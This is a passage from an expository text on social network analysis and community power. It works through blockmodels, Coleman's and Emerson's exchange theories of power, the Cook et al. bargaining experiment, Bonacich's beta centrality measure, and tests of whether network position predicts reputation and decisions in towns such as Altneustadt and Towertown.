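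Pattison's reply explains why the two calculations differ, but it does not show that the elites were alike in the ordinary sense. An equation that holds in only one town is not a shared feature. Any two role structures also have a joint reduction, even if it has to treat all relations as the same, so the existence of one is not evidence of similarity. Similarity depends on how many distinctions the reduction keeps. McConaghy therefore seems right about what the towns had in common, though Pattison's method may still be useful for finding a simpler description that fits both. Connecting the algebra with the groups, as Pattison wanted, remains difficult. *A Unified Framework for Equivalences in Social Networks* (2020) still treats grouping actors and simplifying relations as separate analyses that researchers would ideally combine.

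### Choices that change the groups

Even within one town, the groups depend on the researcher's choices. Six organizations can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and 20 organizations in about 52 trillion, so researchers usually need a computer program. White and his colleagues used two, CONCOR and BLOCKER. CONCOR correlates the actors' patterns of ties, then correlates the results, and repeats this until the actors fall into two groups. It can then split each group again, and the researcher decides when to stop. For BLOCKER, the researcher supplies a proposed image, and the program finds every assignment of actors to groups that fits it. It rejects an assignment if even one tie falls in a block that should be empty, so a single wrong survey answer can rule out an otherwise good model.

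White and his colleagues could compare CONCOR's groups with the original researchers' accounts in four of their five cases, and the main groups agreed. This is good evidence that the method can recover real groups. But most of these cases were face-to-face groups of fewer than 20 people, where observers could see who belonged together. Groupings within an elite of 46 people or a network of 73 organizations are harder to check.

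Researchers also have to choose how to measure similarity when equivalence is only approximate. Suppose a bank gives three charities $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and a shop gives them $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000. The correlation between the two sets of gifts is 1, so a method based on correlation treats the donors as equivalent. A method based on the size of the differences, such as Euclidean distance, separates them. Somebody studying influence over the charities would probably want the donors separated.

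The rule for turning densities into ones and zeros can matter just as much. Faust and Wasserman divided 24 countries into six groups, using diplomatic ties and two kinds of trade, which gave 108 blocks. Only 21 blocks were full and 14 were empty. Requiring all ties to be present would therefore give 21 relations between or within groups, while accepting any tie would give 94. They used the overall density of each relation as the cutoff. The cutoff for diplomatic ties was 0.668, so the block from Algeria, Egypt and Syria to Ethiopia, Liberia and Madagascar, with a density of 0.667, became a zero.

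Earlier decisions about the data also affect the groups. If the researcher ignores the direction of the original money flows among the six organizations, then the bank, the factory, the clinic and the shelter all have ties only to the foundation and the fund, so they form a single group that mixes those who supply the money with those who need it.

Using too few groups can hide an important person. Suppose a researcher divides the nine leaders into two groups and puts G, who talks to both parties, with the larger party. Only one of the 18 possible ties between the groups exists, the one between G and S1. That is a density of about 0.06, compared with 0.42 overall, so under the density rule the image shows two camps with no connection between them. If any tie is enough, this one makes every entry in the image a 1, and the image no longer shows the division between the parties.

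## When a central position gives power and when it does not

Centrality scores and blockmodels both start from a record of ties, which rarely shows how much each side needs the other. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American sociologists James Coleman and Richard Emerson built their theories of power on this need. Emerson's theory led to an experiment on the five-person chain from the first section, in which the most central person did not get the best deals.

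### Power as control over what others want

In *The Mathematics of Collective Action* (1973), Coleman models collective decisions as a kind of trade. A legislator who cares about farming but not about harbours can give up a vote on harbours in return for a colleague's vote on farming. In this model, people are powerful if they control things that other powerful people want.

The model needs two sets of numbers. Let $x_{ik}$ be the share of actor $i$'s interest that goes to resource $k$, and $c_{kj}$ the share of resource $k$ that actor $j$ controls. Multiplying interest by control and adding up over all resources gives the dependence of $i$ on $j$:

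$$z_{ij} = \sum_k x_{ik}\, c_{kj}$$

Each actor's interests add up to 1, and so do the shares of control over each resource. Each row of the dependence table $Z$ therefore also adds up to 1.

In an invented case, a town owns all the building land, a bank controls all the loans and a factory controls all the jobs. The town puts 60% of its interest in land, 20% in loans and 20% in jobs. The bank divides its interest equally between land and loans, and the factory between land and jobs. Because each resource has a single owner, the dependence table has the same numbers:

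| Depends on: | Town | Bank | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Factory | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An actor's power is the sum of everyone's dependence on that actor, with each person's dependence weighted by that person's own power:

$$p_j = \sum_i p_i\, z_{ij}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = pZ$$

The equations have a solution, even though the definition looks circular. If all three start with a power of 1/3, one multiplication by $Z$ gives 0.53 for the town and 0.23 for each of the others. After a few more multiplications, the values settle at about 0.56 for the town and 0.22 for each of the others.

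Now suppose that the factory had owned half of the land from the start. The town's power falls to 0.26, the factory's rises to 0.63, and the bank's falls to 0.11. The bank loses about half its power although it controls the same loans and nobody's interests have changed. Counting the bank's ties would not reveal this loss, which occurs because power has moved from the town, which wants loans, to the factory, which doesn't.

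Power depends on interests as much as on control. If the bank's interest in land in the original case drops from 0.5 to 0.1, with the rest of its interest in its own loans, its power rises to 0.59, more than the town's, although it controls nothing new. This makes some sense, because an actor who wants little from others is hard to pressure, but the model overstates the effect. If the bank cared only about its own loans, the model's only solution would give it all the power, because the town would have nothing the bank wanted in exchange for a loan. In reality, the town could still decide who builds on its land.

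The model also assumes an open market in which everyone can trade with everyone. Peter Marsden dropped this assumption in a 1983 article on restricted access in networks. Ties then matter again, because leaders can hardly bargain with people who won't talk to them.

Coleman's model can improve on degree only if the researcher has evidence about interests and control that the network does not provide. Suppose a researcher has recorded only ties and fills in the dependence table by assuming that everyone depends equally on each direct contact. In a connected network whose ties have no direction, power is then always proportional to degree. On the chain of five, D and the two E actors each get 0.25, and the two F actors each get 0.125.

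### From power to decisions

Marsden and Laumann applied the model to a community elite in 1977, linking the exchange of influence resources to how issues were settled. An influence resource is anything a leader can use to affect a decision, such as a council vote or campaign money. Pappi and Kappelhoff used a model of this kind in 1984 to explain local decisions in the second Altneustadt study. Pappi and Melbeck's work that year on leading posts in organizations provides the kind of information needed to estimate who controls what.

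A prediction about a decision also has to take account of how much each actor is willing to spend on it. Suppose the town, with its power of 0.56, puts a tenth of it into supporting a bypass. The bank puts 30% of its power into opposing the bypass, and the factory 20%. The weight on each side is

$$\text{for: } 0.56 \times 0.1 \approx 0.06 \qquad\qquad \text{against: } 0.22 \times 0.3 + 0.22 \times 0.2 = 0.11$$

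The opponents have about twice the weight, so the most powerful actor in town should lose. A researcher who looked only at the outcome of this dispute would probably underrate that actor's general influence. Researchers can test the model by comparing its predictions with the results of several disputes, provided they measure the actors' interests beforehand. If they infer the interests from how hard each actor fought, the model will fit almost any outcome.

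*A Reconceptualization of the Problem of Collective Decisions* (1977) raises the related objection that exchange theory deals with how resources are distributed among actors, but not with how actors then divide them among the outcomes they want. The article proposes a model that covers both steps. Along with interests and control, the model includes requirements, which seems sensible for town politics. A road may need land, money and a council majority, and an actor who controls plenty of money still can't build it without the other two.

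### Dependence and alternatives

Emerson started from two people who deal with each other. In an article of 1962 he proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

B's dependence increases with how much B values what A supplies, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Power in this sense belongs to a relation, so a foundation can have a great deal of power over a clinic that has no other donors and almost none over a hospital that has dozens. Power can also be high on both sides. If a mine is a town's only employer and the town is the mine's only source of labour, each could do the other serious harm, so neither has an advantage.

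The weaker side of an unequal relation has four ways to make it more equal. A clinic that depends on one foundation can learn to manage with less money, or find other donors. It can make itself more valuable to the foundation, perhaps by giving the foundation's director a place of honour at every public event. Or it can join with the other clinics, so that the foundation has no other clinic to fund. Apart from finding new donors, these steps need not change who funds whom. A researcher who recorded the money network before and after could therefore find no difference, even though the foundation now had much less power over the clinic.

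Emerson's rule also explains why dealing with well-connected people can be a disadvantage, although in most accounts of elites, knowing important people is an advantage. A partner with many contacts has many alternatives, and so depends less on any one contact.

### A bargaining experiment on the chain of five

Karen Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi published a test of this idea in 1983. Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, describes the design and reports the main results. The network was the chain of five with one addition, a weak link between the two ends:

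F1 – E1 – D – E2 – F2

Each pair of neighbours on the chain could share 24 points if they agreed on a split. F1 and F2 could also make a deal with each other, but it was worth only 8 points. Each person could take part in only one deal per round.

D comes first on closeness and betweenness, so anyone who equates centrality with power would expect D to do best. The theory of dependence leads to a different forecast. Five people can make at most two deals in a round, so somebody is always left out. There are three ways to make two deals worth 24 points each:

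| Deals | Left out |
|---|---|
| E1 with F1, E2 with F2 | D |
| E1 with F1, E2 with D | F2 |
| E1 with D, E2 with F2 | F1 |

Both E actors always get a deal. D, F1 and F2 compete to be their partners, and one of the three gets nothing. D has two possible partners, as each E does, but both of D's partners can turn to someone else who badly needs a deal.

This competition should increase the stronger side's share until the weaker side has no reason to accept less. F1 and F2 can expect about 4 points each by splitting their 8 evenly, so neither should take less than 4 from an E. The limit is therefore 20 points for E and 4 for F. D has no such fallback and has to match what the F actors offer, so Cook and her colleagues expected D to be as weak as the F actors.

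They ran the experiment with people on this network and also simulated the bargaining on it and on three larger ones. In the larger networks D has three E partners, and each E has one, two or three F partners of its own. The table gives E's average share of the 24 points:

| Network | E's share when dealing with D | E's share when dealing with F |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people, experiment | 13.97 | 15.43 |
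| 5 people, simulation | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 7 people, simulation | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 10 people, simulation | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 people, simulation | 19.34 | 20.00 |

E got more than half of the points in every case, including against D. In the experiment, D kept about 10 points per deal and F about 8.6.

Each position's average leaves out the rounds in which the person there made no deal. If the three sets of deals in the table above were equally common, D and each F would have made no deal in a third of the rounds, while each E would have made one in every round. Average earnings per round would then be about 14.9 points for an E, 6.7 for D and 5.7 for an F. D would lose more points from being left out than from the poor terms of its deals.

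The people in the experiment stayed far from the limit of 20 to 4. They may have thought an even split was fair, or needed more rounds to discover how strong or weak they were. The simulations came closer, and reached 20.00 when each E had three F partners competing for it. But simulated bargainers follow rules that the researchers wrote, so these results show what the theory implies for larger networks more than how people behave in them. The evidence here on human bargainers comes from only one network, in which the centre had a clear but moderate disadvantage.

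Cook and her colleagues had also expected D and F to be equally weak, but D had a small lead over F in the experiment and in all four simulations.

Coleman's model can reproduce the whole ranking, but only if the researcher already knows that E is fairly independent, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. For example, if each E depends on itself for 0.6 and on each neighbour for 0.2, D depends equally on both E actors, and each F depends entirely on its E, then power is 0.36 for each E, 0.14 for D and 0.07 for each F.

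### Positive and negative connection

The rule of one deal per round produced the result. If E1 deals with D, it can't deal with F1 in the same round. This is a negative connection, in which using one relation means not using another. If a company can buy the same AI service from either of two suppliers, its relations with them are negatively connected, and each supplier could lose the sale to the other.

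In a positive connection, an actor gets from one relation what it passes on through another. A wholesaler has to buy from farmers before it can sell to shops, and a gossip has to hear a story before repeating it. If D carried news between the two halves of the chain, E1 could reach E2 only through D, and D would have the kind of control that Freeman associated with betweenness.

The shape of the network does not determine the kind of connection. If Cook and her colleagues had allowed two deals per round, the diagram would have looked the same, but all four strong links could have been used every round. Nobody would have been left out, and E would have had no threat to make.

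Many organizations have both positively and negatively connected relations. A community fund can only give money that donors have given it, so its relations with donors are positively connected to its relations with charities. If its budget is fixed, its relations with different charities are negatively connected, because a larger grant to a clinic means a smaller one for a shelter. The fund may therefore be dependent on donors but have power over charities, and a single score would average these two opposite situations.

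### One measure for both cases

Bonacich wanted a measure that could handle both kinds of connection. In his formula each actor's score depends on the scores of its contacts:

$$c_i = \sum_j (\alpha + \beta c_j)\, a_{ij}$$

As before, $a_{ij}$ is 1 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The number $\alpha$ only sets the scale, so the important choice is $\beta$. If $\beta$ is positive, well-connected contacts raise an actor's score, which suits positive connections. If $\beta$ is negative, well-connected contacts lower the score, which suits negative connections. If $\beta$ is 0, the score is a multiple of degree.

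In matrix form, with $A$ for the table of ties, $I$ for the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, the solution is

$$c = \alpha (I - \beta A)^{-1} A \mathbf{1} = \alpha \left( A\mathbf{1} + \beta A^2\mathbf{1} + \beta^2 A^3\mathbf{1} + \dots \right)$$

The sum on the right counts routes of every length from each actor, including routes that double back. It is finite only if $|\beta| < 1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. For the chain of five, $1/\lambda$ is about 0.577 if we leave out the weak link, as Bonacich does.

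Suppose $\beta$ is between 0 and this limit, and everyone sends a message to each contact. If $\beta$ is the chance that a recipient passes a message on to any given contact, then with $\alpha = 1$ each person's score is the expected number of messages they set off, directly or through others.

Bonacich uses a small hierarchy to show what this adds to a count of ties. A president has one direct subordinate, a manager, who has two. In 1969 a critic objected that an earlier measure of this kind would probably rank the head of the secretarial pool above the president. With $\alpha = 1$, the manager scores 2 and the president scores $1 + 2\beta$, so the president ranks higher when $\beta$ is above 0.5, meaning that orders are more likely than not to be passed down. If the manager ignores the president, the president should score lower.

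For negative $\beta$ the idea of passing on messages no longer applies, but the sum is still informative. Direct ties count in an actor's favour, routes of two steps count against, routes of three steps count in favour again, and so on. With $\beta = -0.5$, D's score is

$$2 - 2 + 1.5 - 1.5 + 1.125 - 1.125 + \dots = 0$$

D's two contacts are worth 2 points, and the contacts that they have in turn take those points away. On the same chain, with $\alpha = 1$, different values of $\beta$ give:

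| $\beta$ | D | E1, E2 | F1, F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 4.38 | 3.97 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 1.10 | 1.51 | 0.55 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.55 | −2.16 | 3.78 | −1.08 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. D is ahead of E for every positive $\beta$ and behind E for every negative one. D is also ahead of F when $\beta$ is between −0.5 and 0, which agrees with the small lead that Cook and her colleagues hadn't expected. D and F are tied at −0.5, and F is ahead at −0.55.

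### How well the measure fits

The larger networks support Bonacich's formula less than the chain does. In the seven-person network, the formula ranks D above E whatever the value of $\beta$, although E did best in the simulation. Each actor's contacts there have twice as many contacts in total as the actor has, so taking them into account doesn't change the ranking. Bonacich got the right ranking by letting the F actors count towards E's score but not E towards theirs, with $\beta$ at −0.4 or −0.5. He calls this solution ad hoc, and he made the change knowing the result, so the ranking can't count as a successful prediction.

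The 13-person network fits, but not only when $\beta$ is negative. Each E has four contacts there and D has three, so E also comes first if $\beta$ is 0 or slightly positive, and a plain count of ties puts E first too. The five-person and ten-person networks are therefore the only cases where a negative $\beta$ makes a difference and the unmodified formula gets the order right.

A researcher studying a town would also have to choose $\beta$ without knowing the answer. The measure's RDocumentation page warns that scores are unstable when the size of $\beta$ changes, particularly if $\beta$ is negative, and advises basing the choice on theory. Rodan (2020), in *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, finds that the choice hardly matters in dense networks with few chains and few pendants (actors with only one tie). The chain of five is close to the opposite case, with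 a pendant at each end.

The nine leaders from the section on Altneustadt, where only G links the two parties, are a more realistic test. With $\alpha = 1$ the scores are:

| $\beta$ | C1 | C2–C5 | G | S1 | S2, S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24.4 | 22.2 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| −0.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

C1 is first in both rows, so a researcher looking for the top leader would not need to settle the sign of $\beta$. G came second on closeness, just behind C1, but G's rank changes most with the sign of $\beta$. With a positive $\beta$, G is ahead of everyone in the smaller party, and with a negative one G is last. If G carries news between the parties, the news travels further because G's contacts have many other contacts. But if G tries to sell the two parties a vote that they could get from their own members, G has very little to bargain with.

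Bonacich's idea that power can come from having powerless contacts seems to contradict Coleman's idea that people gain power when powerful people depend on them. The ideas differ because they start from different data. Coleman's table records dependence directly, with alternatives already taken into account. Bonacich has only the ties, and treats a contact's other ties as a sign that the contact has alternatives. This inference about dependence can be wrong, since a hospital with 20 suppliers may have only one that sells oxygen.

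### What this means for the town studies

The experiment does not show that central leaders in Altneustadt were weak. The survey asked whom people discussed town affairs with, and a leader who tells the mayor about a plan can still tell the bank director. Because such information can be passed on, connections are mostly positive. The older experiments on communication, which linked central positions with leadership, are therefore the better guide. Laumann and Pappi's principle of integrative centrality also concerns people who bring others together, which is closer to passing on messages than to dividing points.

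Information can still be scarce. A tip about a planned road is worth much more to a landowner if the neighbours haven't heard it, so once a source has told one person, the tip is worth less to the next. Time is also limited. In his later work on national policy, Pappi treated interest groups' access to decision-makers as a central influence resource. If a minister can see only a few lobbyists a week, lobbyists compete for appointments, and a record of who talks to whom partly shows who succeeded. The minister's power over the lobbyists then comes from how many want a meeting, but the network includes only those who got one.

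Money and support are more often exclusive. A factory can't give the same $10,000 to two charities, and a union that backs one candidate for mayor usually can't back the other. The information, money and support networks in Towertown may therefore need different measures, even where the same organizations have ties in all three. Adding the networks together would mix positive and negative connections. Money can also flow one way without any negotiation, whereas every deal in the experiment required both sides to agree.

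Shared directors are harder to classify, because a person who sits on two boards need not pass anything between them. Bonacich cites his research with William Roy on American railroads in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The most central railroads in the network of shared directors were not especially important. The powerful companies were at the centre of separate communities of interest, while the companies in the middle of the whole network were on the edge of every community. Roy and Bonacich used a different measure, but Bonacich notes that the pattern matches a negative $\beta$. A network split into camps can produce this pattern even without bargaining over exclusive deals, which matters for a town like Altneustadt with its CDU and SPD cliques. G's low score in the second row may therefore be right even if G never sells anyone a vote.

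A researcher can use the ties a survey has already recorded to find out whether a town is split into camps, but has to ask further questions to find out whether relations exclude each other. Bonacich warns that his measure may be very misleading if actors differ in things outside the network, such as the value of what they offer or their ties to outsiders, and in a town they always do. After asking "Who gives you money?", a better survey would also ask how much of the budget that money covers and where else the organization could get it.

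## Does network position predict reputations and decisions?

Asking about budgets and alternatives would give a better record of dependence, but researchers would still need evidence from outside the network to show that central people have influence. They can check whether central people have a reputation for influence, whether leaders who are close in the network take the same side in a dispute, and whether central people get their way. A network may predict one of these outcomes but not another. For example, a trusted mediator can have a strong reputation and still lose most votes, and two friends can take the same side in every dispute without affecting the decisions.

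### Reputations from the people who report the ties

In his review of research up to 1994, Mizruchi concludes that most studies of centrality and power found at least some meaningful association between the two. Reputed influence is often the easiest measure of power to collect, because researchers can ask about it in the survey that records the ties. But the data on both centrality and power then come from the same people.

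Suppose 40 informants say whom they talk to and who is influential. They name a contact as influential half the time, because contacts come to mind easily, and anyone else 10% of the time. Two leaders have exactly the same influence, but one talks to 30 of the informants and the other to 10. On average they receive these nominations:

| | Leader with 30 contacts | Leader with 10 contacts |
|---|---|---|
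| From contacts | 15 | 5 |
| From everyone else | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

The first leader has twice the reputation of the second but no more influence. Taking ties from one half of the informants and reputations from the other doesn't solve the problem. The first leader has about 15 contacts in each half and the second leader has about 5, so the half reporting reputations would still give them about 8 and 4 nominations. Splitting the informants only prevents one person's mistakes from affecting both measures.

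A better measure is the share of people with no tie to the leader who nominate that leader. Here that share is 10% for both leaders, which correctly shows no difference. The measure is still imperfect because people without a tie may have heard the leader's name from the leader's many contacts. It also fails for a leader who knows everyone, because there is no one without a tie to survey.

In one public health study, the number of an actor's ties correlated at 0.49 with rated power and influence, 0.42 with rated involvement and 0.40 with rated contributions of resources, but at −0.02 with overall trust. Closeness, another measure of centrality, gave almost the same results, with correlations of 0.47 for power and 0.03 for trust.

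The result for trust counts against one form of circularity. If people simply rated their contacts highly on everything, well-connected actors would have scored high on trust too. But the raters may still have judged power by how busy an actor seemed, since power, involvement and contributions all had similar correlations with the number of ties. A correlation of 0.49 also means that the number of ties accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rated power, so the raters must have seen many actors as more or less powerful than their ties suggest.

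Some researchers use a tie as the measure of influence and don't test whether network position predicts reputations or decisions. Serdült (2005), in *Anwendungen Sozialer Netzwerkanalyse*, a Swiss collection on applied network analysis, writes that the mutual exchange of information on political matters is one of the most common ways to study influence in policy networks. Measuring influence this way may be sensible, but a study that does so can't then cite the exchange of information as evidence that central actors are influential.

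Reputations can also create influence. If councillors believe that a banker can block any proposal, they may consult her before every vote, which gives her both a central position and real influence. Writing about surveys of personal networks, Serdült similarly points out that the network a person perceives can affect behaviour just as the actual one can. A researcher who finds that central people have strong reputations may therefore have found real influence, but can't tell whether the ties produced it or resulted from it.

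Researchers can compare a group's general reputation with its reported involvement in specific issues. In *Group Involvements in City Politics and Pluralist Theory*, Schumaker (2013) asked 75 councillors and mayors in eight cities around Kansas City how organized, active and influential various groups were overall, and how these groups had been involved in 73 issues. A group that officials call powerful but can't connect with any issue probably has an inflated reputation, or is powerful in some way that doesn't require involvement. But both assessments come from the same officials, about nine per city, and an official who thinks the Chamber of Commerce is powerful may be quicker to remember its part in a dispute.

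### Which side people take

The second test uses the sides people take in actual disputes. *Networks of Collective Action* has a chapter on how Altneustadt's issues were resolved. It works towards a typology of local issues, explains how Laumann and Pappi chose the issues they studied, and maps the cleavages between leaders. If the discussion network reflects political divisions, leaders who disagreed about the non-denominational school, for example, should be farther apart in it than leaders who agreed.

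The nine invented leaders from the section on Altneustadt show how to test this. Five belong to one party (C1 to C5), three to another (S1 to S3), and G talks to one leader in each. In a dispute about a school, the C leaders are in favour, and G and the S leaders are against. In a dispute about a factory, C1, C2, C3, S1 and S2 are in favour, and the other four are against.

| | Average distance, same side | Average distance, opposite sides | Difference |
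|---|---|---|---|
| School | 1.13 | 3.05 | 1.93 |
| Factory | 2.38 | 2.05 | −0.33 |

The sides follow the network's divisions in the first dispute but not in the second. To judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the researcher can recalculate it for every other way of dividing the same people into sides of the same size. Nine people can split into five and four in 126 ways, and the division over the school gives the largest difference, so the probability of getting it by chance is 1 in 126, or about 0.8%. This method also avoids treating the 36 pairs as independent.

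Even a clear result does not show why the sides follow the network. C2 may have persuaded C3, or both may have supported the school because their party did. To separate these explanations, the researcher should look for people whose ties and party would predict different sides. Persuasion would be more plausible if C leaders with friends in the other party were more likely to break with their own party, and if those friendships began before the dispute.

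Leaders may also agree without talking to each other. Mizruchi explains that researchers who group people by structural equivalence expect equivalent people to behave alike even if they have never met, partly because they hear from the same sources. Burt suggested that equivalent people also compete for the favour of the same third parties and copy each other to avoid falling behind. Two builders who both depend on the town's planning office might each support its new road because the other does. Average distance can't distinguish common sources from competition, because the builders are two steps apart in either case.

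Research on voters partly supports the idea that ties predict political choices. Serdült describes a 1987 American survey that asked respondents about three people they discussed politics with. The form and content of these personal networks affected respondents' attitudes and behaviour even after researchers allowed for their own party preference and social background. But respondents also reported the party preferences of their discussion partners, and people tend to overestimate how close their contacts are to their own party. Altneustadt's leaders likewise reported what they thought others wanted in each dispute, but those others had often answered the same question about themselves, so the researchers could compare the two answers.

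### Comparing Altneustadt and Towertown

Laumann, Marsden and Galaskiewicz extended this approach in *Community-Elite Influence Structures* (1977) by studying controversies in Towertown as well as Altneustadt. The second town matters because a match between the network and the sides people take in a single town could reflect that town's party system more than anything general about elites.

A researcher also needs more than one dispute to tell whether a town has lasting camps or coalitions that change with the issue, because a single dispute always divides everyone who takes a position into two sides. Suppose a town has four disputes. If leaders always follow one of two parties that disagree every time, two leaders from the same party agree in all four disputes, and two from different parties agree in none. If leaders instead choose sides independently and with even chances, a given pair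 agrees in two disputes on average and has a 1 in 16 chance of agreeing in all four. The researcher can look for these patterns by counting how many pairs agree in zero, one, two, three or four disputes.

The principle of integrative centrality seems more likely to hold in a town with changing coalitions than in one with lasting camps. When coalitions change, somebody has to put together a new majority each time, and people with contacts in every part of the network are better placed to do it. In a town with lasting camps, a leader's camp best predicts which side the leader will take, and overall centrality adds little.

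Melbeck used both towns to study how institutions affect networks, with information as the most important kind of tie. He distinguished the network of a whole policy domain, such as education, from the network that forms around a particular decision, such as where to build a school. In theory, the different institutions of the German and American towns should have produced different networks, and he found such differences in the data.

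This supports the view that a network partly reflects the rules people work under. If a town's constitution requires the mayor to prepare every council decision, the mayor will be central whoever holds the post, and will probably have influence too. The law would then explain both the position and the influence. But two towns are too few to show which institution mattered. Altneustadt and Towertown differed in country, economy and local government, and any of these differences could have shaped who informed whom.

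Melbeck also found that the group of people involved in a specific issue differed from the group that the town's leaders usually talked to, and that the size of the difference depended on the phase of the political process. A general question about whom leaders talk to may therefore describe the network well in one phase of a decision and poorly in another. Suppose a small group of planners and landowners drafts a proposal, and the council discusses it six months later. A survey about town affairs in general may put the councillors in the centre, even if the planners had already settled most of the details.

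Researchers can avoid this problem by studying one policy at a time. Helbling, Egli and Matter (2005), in *Lokale Eliten und kommunale Politiknetzwerke*, looked for the influential actors in a Swiss municipality's naturalization policy, which concerns who may become a citizen. Another contribution to the same Swiss collection compares decision-making in domestic and foreign policy at the national level. Centrality is more likely to match influence in a study of a single policy, because the ties and the decisions concern the same subject. But such a study reveals less about who runs the town, since someone with decisive influence over citizenship may have none over building permits.

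### Who gets their way

Success in decisions is the hardest evidence to dismiss, and central organizations in Towertown did have more of it. But people can be on the winning side without having done anything to make it win. Suppose nine leaders decide by majority vote, and each makes up his or her own mind independently, with even chances of voting yes or no. The probability that a given leader is on the winning side is

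$$\frac{1}{2} + \binom{8}{4}\frac{1}{2^9} \approx 0.64$$

If the other eight have already decided the result, the leader agrees with it half the time. If they split four to four, which happens in about 27% of votes, the leader breaks the tie and always wins. Overall, the leader wins nearly two thirds of the time, as would any other participant, without persuading anybody.

Shared interests make the problem worse. Suppose the five C leaders always vote alike because they own similar businesses, while G and the S leaders decide independently. The C leaders then win every vote, and each of the other four wins half the time. Across the nine leaders, the share of votes won has a correlation of −0.47 with the sum of a leader's distances to the others, so leaders who are closer to everyone else tend to win more. But C5 wins as often as C1, and neither has changed anyone's mind. The correlation exists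 because members of the largest group win every vote and also have many close contacts.

Four disputes also provide little evidence about individuals. If a coin toss put each of Altneustadt's 46 leaders on the winning or losing side of each dispute, about three of them would win all four. Similarly, coin tosses would correctly predict the results of all four disputes one time in 16. A theory that predicts all four should at least do better than simple rivals, such as the prediction that the side with more leaders wins.

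A better test is whether others moved towards a leader's opinion. The researcher would need to ask everyone's opinion before the debate starts and again before the vote. If people with ties to C1 moved towards C1's opinion more often than people without such ties did, and more often than they moved towards the opinions of less central leaders, that would be good evidence of influence. The evidence would be stronger if C1 started in the minority, since people often join whichever side looks likely to win.

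Another problem of town studies is that people may become central because they are already influential. Laboratory experiments avoid this because the experimenter decides who can communicate with whom. Mizruchi describes a 1951 experiment in which Harold Leavitt compared several patterns of communication. The gap in influence between the most and least central members grew as the pattern became more hierarchical, and was presumably largest when everyone had to communicate through one person. This is strong evidence that position can cause influence, but only in small groups that share a task and, unlike Altneustadt's leaders, can't use other channels.

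Central people don't always do well, either. Mizruchi cites a study by Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner of a price-fixing conspiracy among American makers of electrical equipment, in which the most central participants were the most likely to be found guilty. He attributes this to their central place in the communication network, which made them easier to detect. They may well have had a lot of influence in the conspiracy, so a researcher who measured only what happened to them could underestimate it. It matters whether a study measures the group's decision or the benefit to the person.

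Whether central actors get their way may also depend on whether they can form coalitions. According to Mizruchi, Marsden showed in 1987 that the relative power of actors central to a whole network depends on how far central actors can do this. In a town, two central leaders from rival parties might each be weak alone but able to pass nearly anything together. Their centrality scores would be the same whether or not they were willing to work together.

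### Networks without a centre

Some policy networks have hardly anyone at the centre, where Laumann and Pappi expected to find coordinators. In a study of American national policy in agriculture, energy, health and labour, published in 1990, John Heinz, Laumann, Robert Nelson and Robert Salisbury found a "hollow core", with no central figures who brokered between the different interests.

Influence does not necessarily increase towards the centre of a network. A group that represents one crop may get the subsidy it wants while having little to do with groups that represent other crops. It could be powerful at the edge of the network because nobody else cares about that subsidy. To find out whether the centre is empty, researchers need to check how far the top-scoring actor is ahead of the others and whether it actually connects groups with conflicting interests.

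Where researchers draw a network's boundary also affects whether its core appears hollow. Some research on narrower groups of lawyers has found go-betweens in the core, whereas studies of broader samples of lawyers active in national policy have found hollow cores. Both findings can be right, because a lawyer may be the main go-between among people with similar aims but have no role in bringing them together with their opponents.

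Local civic life can lack a single centre too. In *The Integrative Power of Civic Networks*, Baldassarri and Diani (2007) found that the networks of participatory associations in Glasgow and Bristol were much closer to a polycentric ideal type than to a hierarchical one. A polycentric network consists of several dense clusters with a few ties between them. In a hierarchical network, one or a few central organizations have ties to many others, which have no ties among themselves.

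The kinds of tie help to explain this pattern. Associations formed strong bonds mostly inside the clusters, where they shared core members and worked together. Ties between clusters were more often limited to exchanging information and resources for a particular purpose. Associations built deep relations with others that had the same interests, and looked for practical allies among groups only marginally committed to their main goals. For instance, a tenants' association might share activists with another tenants' group and work with an environmental group on a single campaign.

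A polycentric network depends little on any one member, as an invented example with 12 associations shows. The associations form three clusters of four, and everyone in a cluster has ties to everyone else in it. One tie connects each pair of clusters, and no association has more than one of these ties. If any association drops out, the other 11 can still all reach each other. In a star of 12, where the other 11 have ties only to the central organization, losing that organization isolates all of them. Freeman's centralization score is 1 for the star and about 0.05 for the three clusters.

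Baldassarri and Diani argue that power differences are small in a polycentric network because no single actor is essential to holding it together or mobilizing the others. The drawback is that large joint campaigns require broad agreement, whereas in a hierarchy a few central organizations could start one. This argument is reasonable, but it infers power from structure, and that inference needs testing. One association in a cluster may have all the money or the only full-time staff, which could give it power that the network structure doesn't reveal.

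Baldassarri and Diani include only associations that are formally independent of the state. That suits a study of civil society, but it leaves out the city council, which many associations probably need for permits, meeting rooms or grants. Adding a council with ties to all 12 associations in the example raises the centralization score from 0.05 to 0.68, even though the ties among the associations stay the same. Their finding is therefore good evidence about relations among associations, but weak evidence about how power is distributed in Glasgow or Bristol as a whole.

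It is also unclear whether a network needs a centre to be effective. MDRC notes public management research suggesting that networks with one or a few coordinating brokers may be more effective than networks with many. Its own study of nine Chicago neighbourhoods found that such hub-and-spoke arrangements don't always serve local groups well. In Chicago Southwest, well-connected organizations also had close ties to each other, and this coincided with the successful completion of many school projects. This is only one neighbourhood, and successful projects may have brought the organizations together. Still, the case suggests that a town can get things done through a group of equals, with no single member standing out on a network map.

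### Influence that leaves no tie

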